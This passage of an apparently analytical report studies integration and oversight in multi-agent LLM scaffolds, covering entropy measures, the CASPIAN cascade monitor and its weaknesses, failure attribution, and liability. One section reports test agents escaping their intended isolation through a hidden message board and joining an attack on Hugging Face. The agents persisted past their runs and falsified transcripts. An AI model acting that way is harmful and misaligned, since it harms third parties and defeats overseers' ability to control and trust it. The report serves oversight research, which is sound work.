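H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term represents uncertainty that rises and falls by smaller and smaller amounts while the orchestrator works out the task. The logarithm represents uncertainty that grows as text accumulates in the context, and H₀ is a constant baseline.

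The fitted amplitude A ranged from 2.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 8.42 for GPT-4.1. These values describe the shape of the curve and are not bits of uncertainty, since a choice among seven subagents has at most 2.81 bits of entropy. The curve has six adjustable constants and the main fits cover six steps, so a good fit is weak evidence for the physical model behind it.

An experiment in the same study is more informative about dependence. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the subagents' outputs with clean, correct evidence, the amplitude fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they added noise to the outputs, it rose to 9.85. The subagents' outputs clearly affect how the orchestrator chooses. But the researchers changed the quality of the intermediate outputs as a whole, so the result does not show which subagent matters most or how the orchestrator influences the subagents.

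Entropy by itself cannot show how much the orchestrator depends on its subagents. If it chooses at random, the entropy is 2.81 bits whatever the subagents report. If it always calls the subagent that the last report recommends, the entropy at each step is 0, although the reports control its choice completely. The study measured H(choice|context), the uncertainty that remains once the context is given, whereas the dependence is

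I(choice;context) = H(choice) − H(choice|context)

H(choice) is the entropy of the choice probabilities averaged over many contexts. Suppose the orchestrator is certain to call the web searcher in half of the contexts and the programmer in the other half. The entropy is 0 in every context, but the average probabilities are ½ and ½, so H(choice) and the mutual information are both 1 bit. Zhu and colleagues' records should be enough for this calculation.

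The context also includes the user's request, so even the mutual information would not isolate the subagents' influence. To isolate one subagent's influence, a researcher could replay a run with that subagent's report changed and compare the orchestrator's probabilities in the two runs. Comparing probabilities would need far fewer continuations than observing which subagent the orchestrator called.

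Such a replay could also help explain another of the study's findings. Setting GPT-5 to reason less reduced its token use by about 69% and raised its rate of successful steps as an orchestrator from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning crowds out the subagents' reports and the original instructions. If so, changing a report should have less effect on an orchestrator's choices when it reasons at length. Its self-prediction might also be higher, so it would look more individual while doing the job worse.

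### Performance is a poor guide to integration

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim et al., Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison of coordination designs. Its 260 configurations cover a single agent and four kinds of team: independent agents, agents with an orchestrator, agents that all talk to each other, and a hybrid of the last two.

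The effect of an orchestrator depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, the orchestrated teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On a benchmark for planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, they scored 50.3% lower. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

The financial result is the best reason not to treat better performance as evidence of integration. In Kim and colleagues' example, one subagent studied regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The largest gain came on a task with parts that agents could work on separately, so these subagents may have had little influence on one another.

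In the crafting example, the orchestrator assigned one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary. The team did worse because its agents duplicated easy work and used their budget on messages. A measurement of individuality would have to establish whether those messages changed any agent's next action, which the scores cannot show.

Kim and colleagues also report "redundancy", but not in PID's sense. They define it in one place as the average similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Suppose one agent reports that file A contains no problems, and another uses the same template to report that file B contains none. The texts are very similar, but the reports cover different files. PID would have to compare the information the reports give about a chosen target, such as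 which file contains a bug.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold for independent agents and 4.4-fold for orchestrated ones. They estimated these factors from the tokens in traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. When errors were measured by failed tasks, the ratio of multi-agent to single-agent errors was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Neither method measures how a change in one subagent affects another.

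Kim and colleagues' main practical finding is that extra agents are unlikely to help when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. On two validation benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of configurations. It can help a developer decide whether to build a team, but two teams on the same side of the threshold could have completely different profiles. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the threshold may have changed since.

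Swapping components has the same limitation when the only outcome measured is a score. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that was allowed to reason before acting. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it scored 23.0 with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with subagents of 8 billion and 23.6 with subagents of 32 billion. These scores are consistent with the subagents being interchangeable tools, but also with the larger ones ignoring more of their orders or sending back reports that changed the orchestrator's plans.

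Kim and colleagues' design would still be a good starting point for measuring individuality, because it isolates the effect of who can communicate with whom. A researcher could run the same task with independent agents and with an orchestrator that sends findings back to its subagents. The independent agents never receive one another's results, so their joint scores would show how much apparent integration comes from the shared task and model.

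## What does integration change for oversight?

Integration determines which records an overseer has to read together and what happens when somebody stops an agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent. They argue that even there, checking agents one at a time is not enough, because a group of safe agents can still be unsafe. Their six main failure modes, which range from misread messages to agents that reinforce each other's errors, all concern what happens between agents.

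### Reading the transcripts

Suppose an overseer, either a person or a program, is looking for one fault in a scaffold with 20 subagents. If the fault is a mistake in an instruction that all 20 received, the information about it is redundant and any transcript will show it. If the fault is that one subagent deleted a file no other subagent used, the information is unique to that subagent's transcript.

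A fault can also lie in how subagents' choices combine. One subagent might write a function that returns a price, while another writes code that uses the price. Either dollars or cents would work, as long as both subagents use the same unit. If each choice is like an independent coin toss, the fault is the exclusive-or of the two, and neither transcript alone gives any information about it. Reid and colleagues' list includes this kind of failure, in which an agent makes a wrong assumption about what another knows or will do.

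The table shows the chance of finding the fault if the overseer picks transcripts at random and recognises the fault whenever the necessary information is in them.

| Where the information is | One overseer reads 5 of 20 | 20 overseers read one each |
|---|---|---|
| In every transcript | 100% | Found |
| In one transcript | 25% | Found |
| Split between two | 5% | Not found |
| Split among three | 0.9% | Not found |

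In the last column, somebody reads every transcript, but the split faults still go unnoticed because each reader sees only correct code. A supervisor who receives only the readers' verdicts can't do any better, because of the data-processing inequality. The readers would also have to report the unit of the price, but they can't know in advance which details will matter.

Reading every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 transcripts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is more realistic to read together only the transcripts of agents that contribute to the same file or output. The orchestrator's transcript contains all the reports, but it will show the mismatch only if both reports happen to mention the unit.

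Redundant information is easy to find but easy to overrate. Reid and colleagues warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. If 20 agents all report that some code is safe, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their reports are worth about 1.9 independent opinions, according to the formula that Batra and colleagues used for three debaters (20/(1 + 19 × 0.5)). An automated overseer that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spot and add very little.

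### Stopping or correcting one agent

If several agents hold the same information, stopping one will probably change little, and the others may soon undo a correction to one. For a correction to last, an overseer would have to correct whatever the agents share, such as an instruction or a notes file, or correct many agents at once.

If an agent with unique information stops, its part of the work fails and the rest continues. Anything in its context window is lost unless the scaffold saved it. The loss can be hard to see, because an orchestrator that should have received three reports may write a fluent answer from two.

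Synergy makes it harder to predict what happens when a subagent stops. In the previous section, an orchestrator reported a conflict whenever two random verdicts differed. Suppose one subagent stops and the orchestrator treats its missing verdict as "safe". The orchestrator will then report a conflict whenever the other subagent says "unsafe", and its output will match what it would have reported with both subagents only half the time. This may be worse for the user than a crash, because the scaffold still produces output in the usual format.

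The system can also reroute work after an overseer stops an agent. An orchestrator can start a replacement with the same model and prompt, which may well repeat the behavior that made the overseer intervene. In a collective with a shared queue, another agent can claim the task. Stopping the orchestrator prevents new subagents from starting, but those already running in the background may finish work that nobody collects.

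When agents keep exchanging information, a late correction can reach the wrong agent. Suppose two agents swap notes after every step, and one note contains an error. An overseer who notices the error one step late and corrects the agent that used to have it will change the good note and leave the bad one uncorrected.

A developer can learn much of this in advance by replaying a run from a saved state with one agent removed. Reid and colleagues recommend tests that start with simulations and gradually increase the exposure to real harm, and this test would fit easily into such a series.

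### Monitoring influence during a run

An overseer who cannot read all the transcripts together could instead monitor how strongly the agents depend on one another. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses transfer entropy for this in a program that monitors a scaffold for cascades, in which an error or malicious input spreads from one agent to others and grows. The program tracks messages, shared memory, tool use and execution. The execution signals, such as token use, delays and errors, do not depend on what the agents write.

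After every turn, CASPIAN estimates the following quantity for each channel and each pair of agents that could influence each other:

I(u;v|h)

Here u is the source's current activity, v is the target's, and h is a running average of the target's earlier activity on that channel. CASPIAN turns the activity into lists of numbers and estimates the information from their correlations. This adds less than 1% to the time a turn takes. It then combines the four channels into one matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the influence of agent i on agent j.

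Venkatesh and colleagues call this "causal influence", but they define it as predictive dependence, and CASPIAN never changes a message to see what follows. They say that conditioning on the target's history reduces false influence from shared prompts. This should work for a prompt that stays the same, but not for a new instruction that reaches both agents in the same turn.

The warning signs come from the two largest singular values of the matrix, λ₁ and λ₂. Roughly, λ₁ is the strength of the main pattern in which influence spreads, and λ₂ is the strength of the next independent pattern. CASPIAN tracks the relative gap between them:

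g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

Suppose an orchestrator influences each of three subagents by 0.2 bits, and each subagent influences the orchestrator by 0.05 bits. Then λ₁ is √3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.35 and λ₂ is √3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09, so the gap is 0.75. If each subagent's influence rises to 0.15 bits, the gap falls to 0.25.

CASPIAN goes on alert when λ₁ and the sum of the two values both rise while the gap shrinks. It declares a cascade at once if two more conditions hold: the pattern has changed abruptly or spread over several channels, and some route through the agents has no weak link. Otherwise it waits about 1/g turns, then declares a cascade if the alert held for at least half of that time and the pattern changed abruptly or spread over several channels at some point.

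A shrinking gap is not necessarily bad. In the example, it shrank because the orchestrator began to take more notice of its subagents, which could be good teamwork. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the gap stayed large in harmless runs, so the distinction may hold in practice.

However, two of the published formulas are puzzling. CASPIAN divides each entry by the square root of the product of the source's total outgoing influence and the target's total incoming influence before it calculates the singular values. If these totals are ordinary row and column sums, λ₁ is almost exactly 1 however strong the influence is, so it can hardly measure growth. In the second formula, a change counts as abrupt if the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ exceeds the absolute change. If the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the relative change is 0.2 and the absolute change is 0.1. Since the ratio can't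 exceed 1, practically every rise counts as abrupt, so the test adds nothing once the gap is shrinking.

The case for CASPIAN therefore depends on its results. Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios, 169 of them harmless, from the TAMAS and ACIArena benchmarks on four agent frameworks. On the AutoGen framework, with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of the cascades, compared with 71.3% for a language model that read the complete trace and 64.5% for BlindGuard, an earlier program that looks for unusual agents in the communication network. CASPIAN also raised an alarm within five turns in 79.2% of the cases.

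CASPIAN detected 79.0% of cascades on average across all settings. This fell to 61.2% when it followed only messages, and to 60.3% when it used mutual information without conditioning on the target's history. Both the additional channels and the conditioning seem to help a good deal. The results for a debate framework are less reliable, because the detection rate is 84.2% in the comparison with other methods but at most 76.1% for any type of attack in the breakdown.

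A false-alarm rate of 5% would be a problem in everyday use. If one run in 1,000 contained a cascade and CASPIAN detected 79% of cascades, only about one alarm in 64 would be real.

CASPIAN also identifies the agent where the cascade began, the agent that amplified it most and the agent that passed it between parts of the system. It identified the origin correctly in 73% to 86% of successful cascades, depending on the benchmark and framework, but got all three roles right in only 33% to 51%. This is accurate enough to help a person decide where to start reading. However, automatically stopping the agent identified as the origin would stop the wrong one in 14% to 27% of cases, and stopping the right one would not undo what had already spread.

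CASPIAN needs records of all four channels, and Venkatesh and colleagues leave tests against adaptive adversaries to future work. Because the matrix describes agents in pairs, it omits information that two agents carry only in combination. CASPIAN can therefore supplement reading the transcripts together, but not replace it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate, and many of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000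 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but METR's remit did not include checking that report's claims.

The agents influenced one another through a software repository they all used, although the intended architecture gave them no way to do so. An overseer who relied on that architecture would have treated them as separate individuals.

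Some of the evidence suggests a single collective. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Agents whose runs were ending passed their notes to successors. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined the attack. METR believes the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

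Other evidence suggests that there were many agents with separate judgement. Their tasks differed, they sometimes ignored requests to wait, and at least one complained that another had overwritten its work. One agent declined to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

A shared model complicates both readings. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR suggests this may be because similar models were working on similar tasks. The rush to join the attack could also partly reflect one model reacting the same way to the same news. A researcher could test this by comparing agents that read the board with agents that had the same model and similar tasks but never found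 it. The comparison would have to account for agents with impossible tasks being more likely to look for the board.

METR counted messages, assignments and participants, traced messages to the agents that wrote them, and ranked messages by how strongly other agents reacted. These figures are good evidence of influence and division of labour, but they do not measure closure, transfer entropy or synergy, or establish how much of the group's behaviour could be predicted from its own past. Outside events clearly affected the group, which grew when OpenAI launched new batches of agents and shrank when runs ended.

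The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether different model instances colluded. Collusion is separate from integration, because agents can collude on one action while remaining largely independent, and debaters can come to vote almost as one without colluding.

The investigation also gives some idea of how much an overseer has to read. METR first worked with about 285 selected transcripts, which by OpenAI's estimate contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. These were enough to study the agents' reasoning, but not to judge how sophisticated their coordination was. METR could reconstruct the large joint projects only after it received a nearly complete set, which brought the total to about 1,300. This does not prove that the information was synergistic in the technical sense, because unique information spread across many transcripts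 would also have required reading many of them.

Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These reading agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the readers were deceptive. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, though all the cases found were small tests. Any measure of influence calculated from the transcripts would depend on records that agents can falsify.

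The incident includes a rough test of stopping agents. Early on July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same time, including those of all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not determine why. Activity fell considerably, but losing the coordinators may not have been the only reason, since many ordinary participants had also stopped and the attack had produced little that the agents wanted. By July 13, a different agent was coordinating some of the remaining agents.

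The message board also outlasted the agents that wrote on it. A later group found it and adopted a method the earlier agents had developed for signing messages. On July 6, OpenAI had switched to a new copy of the repository, which removed the messages on an earlier board, but agents in new runs set up another within two days. If part of a collective's memory is in a shared environment, an overseer has to control access to that environment as well as stop the agents.

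### Actions and permissions

One could argue that overseers do not need to know how many individuals a scaffold contains. Harm comes from actions, such as deleting a file or using a password, and a program can check each action against a list of permissions regardless of who took it. This requires no probabilities or choice of variables. In July, Hugging Face did not have to settle whether it faced one collective or hundreds of agents before locking them out. Earlier, on July 4, agents used OpenAI's repository so heavily that it failed, and this warning led to a security investigation the next day without anyone needing to understand how the agents were related.

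This is a good argument for starting with actions and permissions, which are simpler to check and don't depend on uncertain estimates. But somebody still has to decide who a permission applies to. Suppose one agent may read customer records and another may publish web pages. Both permissions are reasonable if the agents cannot communicate. If they can, customer records could end up on a public page by mistake, so the overseer should assess the permissions as if one agent held both. Limits on quantity raise the same issue, since a limit of 100 requests per agent allows 1,200 agents to make 120,000 requests. Checking edits against a list of permitted actions also wouldn't reveal the mismatch between dollars and cents, because both edits are allowed.

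To set such limits, the overseer needs to know which agents can influence each other, but not how many individuals they form. The architecture gives a first answer, which measurement can check. If transfer entropy between supposedly isolated agents is clearly higher than in shuffled records, the overseer should look for both a hidden channel and a common cause. This check avoids disputes over how to define synergy, and it would have been relevant in July, when the assumption that the agents were isolated failed.

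## Who is accountable when agents' contributions cannot be separated?

Suppose an online shop lets a scaffold maintain its website, and two subagents make the mistake described in the previous section. One returns prices in cents, the other treats them as dollars, and customers pay a hundred times too much. To fix the scaffold, an engineer has to identify which component caused the overcharge. To hold the scaffold itself responsible, somebody would have to show that it is an agent, something that can answer for what it does. To get their money back, the customers need to know which person or firm is liable. The shop can owe them a refund even if the engineer never finds the fault and the scaffold is not an agent.

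### Finding the decisive step

In what engineers call failure attribution, their part of the problem, a person or program examines the record of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of films at step 12. Another uses the table at step 16 to compare two rankings but overlooks a film, so the answer at step 19 is five shared films instead of six. The decisive step is 16, because the second agent already had the right information.

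The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with one agent and one step, and early attempts to find the step did little better than chance. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran the three original Who&When methods on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the model read the whole record at once, it named the right agent in 60.3% of runs and the right step in 17.4%. When it checked one step at a time, it named the right step more often (28.8%) but the right agent less often (45.1%). With a binary search, it found the right step in 7.1% of runs.

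Newer methods follow the connections between agents. Luo and colleagues trace the final result back through handoffs and repeated content, so that the model reads only the connected steps in detail. Deng and colleagues have a model build a graph of what each step used, then trace how the effects of each suspicious step spread. Luo and colleagues' method identified the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 46.2%, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. Deng and colleagues' method reached 72.3% and 52.7% using GLM-5.2. The models and set-ups differ, so these figures don't show which method is better. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on another benchmark, where runs averaged 156 steps, the best result for identifying the exact step was 23.6%.

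Some published scores are much higher, but they come from planted errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the right answer is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank a record's entries by the words and word fragments in them. The program found the exact step in 90.9% of the study's planted failures, but in only 27.1% of a set of natural ones.

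Part of that gap is due to length. The planted runs average about six entries and the natural ones about 27, so a random guess is right roughly 31% of the time on planted runs and 9% on natural ones. But the program still found 86.8% of the planted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the content words, so it may have learned to recognise how planted errors look rather than what went wrong. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it was right 49.0% of the time overall, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%).

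Attribution also depends on what the scaffold logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the set of natural failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, and it includes what each agent received as well as what it wrote. With complete records, their main method identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. They estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised its step accuracy to 33.3% but barely improved its agent accuracy.

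These tests may also be easier than attribution in practice, because the program is usually given the correct answer to the original task. When Chen and colleagues withheld that answer, accuracy on steps fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Attribution seems to be much easier in runs with a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes these runs from its evaluation because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

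### Failures without a single culprit

A low score may also mean that the question has more than one good answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that models only seemed bad at attribution because the benchmarks accepted just one answer. When a model was sampled several times, its answers matched those of different experts, although repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to match at least one of them.

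This seems partly right. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed their answers, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many failures probably have a culprit that most people would name, but a good many do not.

Which agent is to blame can also depend on the definition. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run could still have been saved until the verifier missed the error. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame, because its error came first and correcting it would have been enough to save the run.

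The mismatch between dollars and cents fits neither definition well. Changing either subagent's unit would have prevented the failure, but neither choice was an error by itself. The opposite problem occurs when two subagents independently put the same wrong figure in a report and either copy is enough to mislead the orchestrator. Correcting only one copy would not prevent the failure, so no single step is decisive. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several faults at once. A program must give a verdict on every agent, and it gets credit only if all the verdicts are correct. This works for the duplicated figure, but somebody still has to decide whether a choice of unit counts as a fault.

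A step can be decisive without looking like a mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates the decisive step in 47 failed runs of coding agents, typically a little over a quarter of the way through. A human annotator answered "no mistake" for seven of these runs, and GPT-5.5 did so for 11. Both may have missed something, but a reasonable choice can also lead to failure.

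### Equal shares, opposite structures

We could divide the outcome among the agents instead of choosing one culprit. Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) describes a way to do this. If the agents joined the system one at a time, each would get credit for whatever changed when it joined. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

Let the credit be information about a target Y, such as whether the scaffold merges faulty code. With two agents there are only two orders, so the first agent's value is

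φ₁ = ½ I(X₁;Y) + ½ [I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y)]

If two agents hold copies of the target bit, whichever joins first contributes 1 bit and the other contributes 0. If the target is the XOR of their bits, the first to join contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In both cases, each agent contributes 0.5 bits when averaged over the two joining orders. Two agents that each know a separate fact worth half a bit also contribute 0.5 bits each.

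| What the agents hold | Credit when joining first | Credit when joining last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bits whose XOR matters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Separate facts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Partial information decomposition shows why this happens. Substituting its terms into the formula gives

φ₁ = U₁ + (R + S)/2

Each agent gets its unique information plus half of the redundancy and half of the synergy. The value doesn't depend on how we define redundancy, because the resulting changes in R, S and U₁ cancel out. But it achieves this by adding redundancy and synergy, which an engineer most needs to keep apart. The engineer has to correct both copies to repair a fault they share, but only one agent to repair the mismatched units. The two middle columns of the table contain this information, so it makes sense to report them along with the average.

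Equal shares can also be unfair. Suppose one subagent finds a bug and another repeats the finding without looking at the code. Their reports are identical, so each gets 0.5 bits, just as they would if both had found the bug independently. Replaying the run with the first subagent's message changed would distinguish the two cases. However, using replay to calculate exact Shapley values would mean testing every group of agents, and 20 agents form more than a million groups. Researchers would have to estimate the values by sampling the orders in which agents could be added to a group.

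### Could the scaffold answer for itself?

When nobody can divide the blame among the parts, assigning it to the whole makes sense only if the whole is an agent, and high integration doesn't establish that.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently, and proposes a causal test for this. The test distinguishes what happens in a run from the rules behind it, which determine how the system chooses its actions and how those actions lead to outcomes. A researcher changes how actions lead to outcomes and checks whether the system then chooses differently.

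The earlier scaffold that fed its subagents' bits back to them fails this test, although its past predicted its future perfectly. Suppose an output of 1 tells another program to archive a file. If we change that program so that 1 deletes the file instead, the bits keep circulating exactly as before. By contrast, an orchestrator that reads its tools' descriptions might well stop using a command after learning that the command now deletes files. The orchestrator could pass the test and still be only weakly an individual, if it mostly follows the user's messages. Integration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for agency in this sense.

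The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include the developer, who would rewrite the rule after learning that files were disappearing, the larger system passes. But then the part that adapts is a person, whom we could already have held responsible.

*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) sets different conditions for agency. An agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to act on both. These attitudes must also be reasonably consistent, and a group can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Suppose a scaffold may merge code if and only if the code is secure, tested and documented. Three reviewers vote on each condition and on whether to merge.

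| | Secure | Tested | Documented | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority holds both that the code meets every condition and that the scaffold must not merge it. Integrating the reviewers more closely would not remove this contradiction. Suppose that after every round each reviewer passes its complete list of verdicts to the next reviewer, who adopts it. Each reviewer's verdicts then depend entirely on another's, and the three reviewers' current verdicts together perfectly predict their next ones. The majority verdicts still contradict each other in every round, because the reviewers are only exchanging the same three lists.

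List and Pettit discuss a remedy in which the group votes only on the conditions and draws the conclusion from the results. The scaffold is then consistent, but it merges code that all three reviewers voted against merging, so examining the reviewers one by one would not identify anyone who approved the merge.

List and Pettit hold that a group agent is responsible only if it also faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The information measures provide little evidence about these conditions. They can show, for example, that the reviewers' votes determine whether the scaffold merges the code, but not whether the scaffold understands why merging insecure code is wrong.

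### How regulators define agentic systems

Existing law and policy already cover agentic AI, but they don't treat it as a separate category. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU AI Act, the OECD's recommendation on AI and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST all cover it under the general term "AI system". The UK's data protection regulator describes agentic AI as language models combined with other tools, and acknowledges that the term has no formal legal definition.

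The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closest to defining the systems in this report. It uses "agentic AI" only for an orchestrator that coordinates several communicating subagents, and calls simpler systems "AI agents". This description is not legally binding.

Osmond and Jego argue that a definition requiring multiple agents excludes systems it should cover. A single model that can use tools in a loop already pursues goals and acts on the world, and it can damage a database as thoroughly as a team can. They also object to definitions that require high levels of autonomy, because these would leave out systems where one model plans and carries out several steps. In their view, the risk depends on the system prompt, the permissions, the coordination code and how well the developer has isolated the system.

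The criticism is persuasive if the definition decides which systems face any rules. A developer could then escape the rules by moving the same work from three subagents into one loop, without changing the system's permissions or the damage it could do. But the number of agents could still justify additional duties. Reid and colleagues point out that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, so a rule might reasonably require developers to test them together.

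### Who pays?

The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, who develops a system, or the deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego think this division breaks down for composite systems. In their example, a firm takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The firm has changed what the model can do, and Osmond and Jego find no clear framework for deciding who is accountable for the result.

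The Act seems to cover more of this case than they acknowledge. It counts as a provider anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, so the firm is probably both provider and deployer of the new system. It is less clear how much responsibility should remain with the model's original maker, who had no say in the database connection. The Act mainly sets duties and fines, while compensation usually depends on other laws.

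That other law often doesn't require anyone to separate the contributions. The overcharged customers bought from the shop, so the shop would normally owe them the difference whichever subagent chose the wrong unit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers injuries and damaged property, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves.

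### "The system did it"

Calling a scaffold one individual could still make it easier for people to avoid blame. The developer can blame the model, the model's maker can blame the permissions, and the deployer can blame both, until it sounds as if the system acted on its own. In a 1980 discussion of public officials, Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands."

Osmond and Jego provide a good answer for one kind of case, in which an agent reads personal data that it doesn't need. They argue that this happens because a developer failed to restrict the agent's access, not because the agent widened its own purpose. They also argue that developers cannot foresee the particular steps an agent will take. These claims are compatible, because a developer can limit an agent's access without predicting its steps. The argument is weaker for the mismatched prices, because both subagents were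 allowed to make their edits. The human failure in that case was that nobody specified a unit or tested the two pieces of code together.

There is a strong case for logging an integrated scaffold as one unit. Chen and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to attribute a failure when the record omits what each agent received, and no single transcript reveals a fault split between two agents. If the subagents come from different suppliers and each keeps only its own log, nobody may be able to reconstruct the failure.

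A similar argument applies to liability. If a firm were liable only when an individual subagent was at fault, it could divide the work so finely that no subagent ever was. This could happen with the three reviewers, since the scaffold merged the code although each of them had voted against it. List and Pettit discuss a comparable case among people, the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed nearly 200. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish. List and Pettit conclude that we should sometimes hold the group responsible as well as its members.

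Unlike a company, however, a scaffold has no money or directors, so treating it as one unit for liability can only mean that the firm that configures and runs it answers for everything it does. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI ran all the agents, so one could identify their operator without deciding how many individuals they formed. This arrangement concentrates responsibility, as long as a firm that says "the system did it" is treated as admitting responsibility.

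The arrangement works best in the setting Reid and colleagues consider, where one organisation controls every agent. Even there, it can be unclear who inside the organisation is responsible. In one of their examples, an agent in the personnel department processes a new employee, another in IT grants access to computers, and a third in finance sets up the salary. The firm answers to outsiders for all three, but each agent still needs a named owner who can change its instructions.

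Agents can be highly integrated even when different firms control them. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that negotiate all day may depend on each other almost completely, although neither firm can configure the other's agent. Strong dependence is a good reason for the firms to keep logs they can match up later, but it would be unfair to make one firm pay for whatever the other's agent did. A legal threshold based on an integration score would also be easy to manipulate, because the score depends on which variables and time step are chosen. Liability should depend on who controls the agents' instructions and permissions, which a court can establish from contracts and configuration files.

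A firm that has paid for the damage will still want to know which component to repair and whether a supplier should share the cost. Failure attribution can help it decide where to look. But the best methods find the exact step in only about half of the Who&When runs, and in far fewer of the longer ones, so the firm would need to confirm the finding by replay before presenting it to a supplier as proof.
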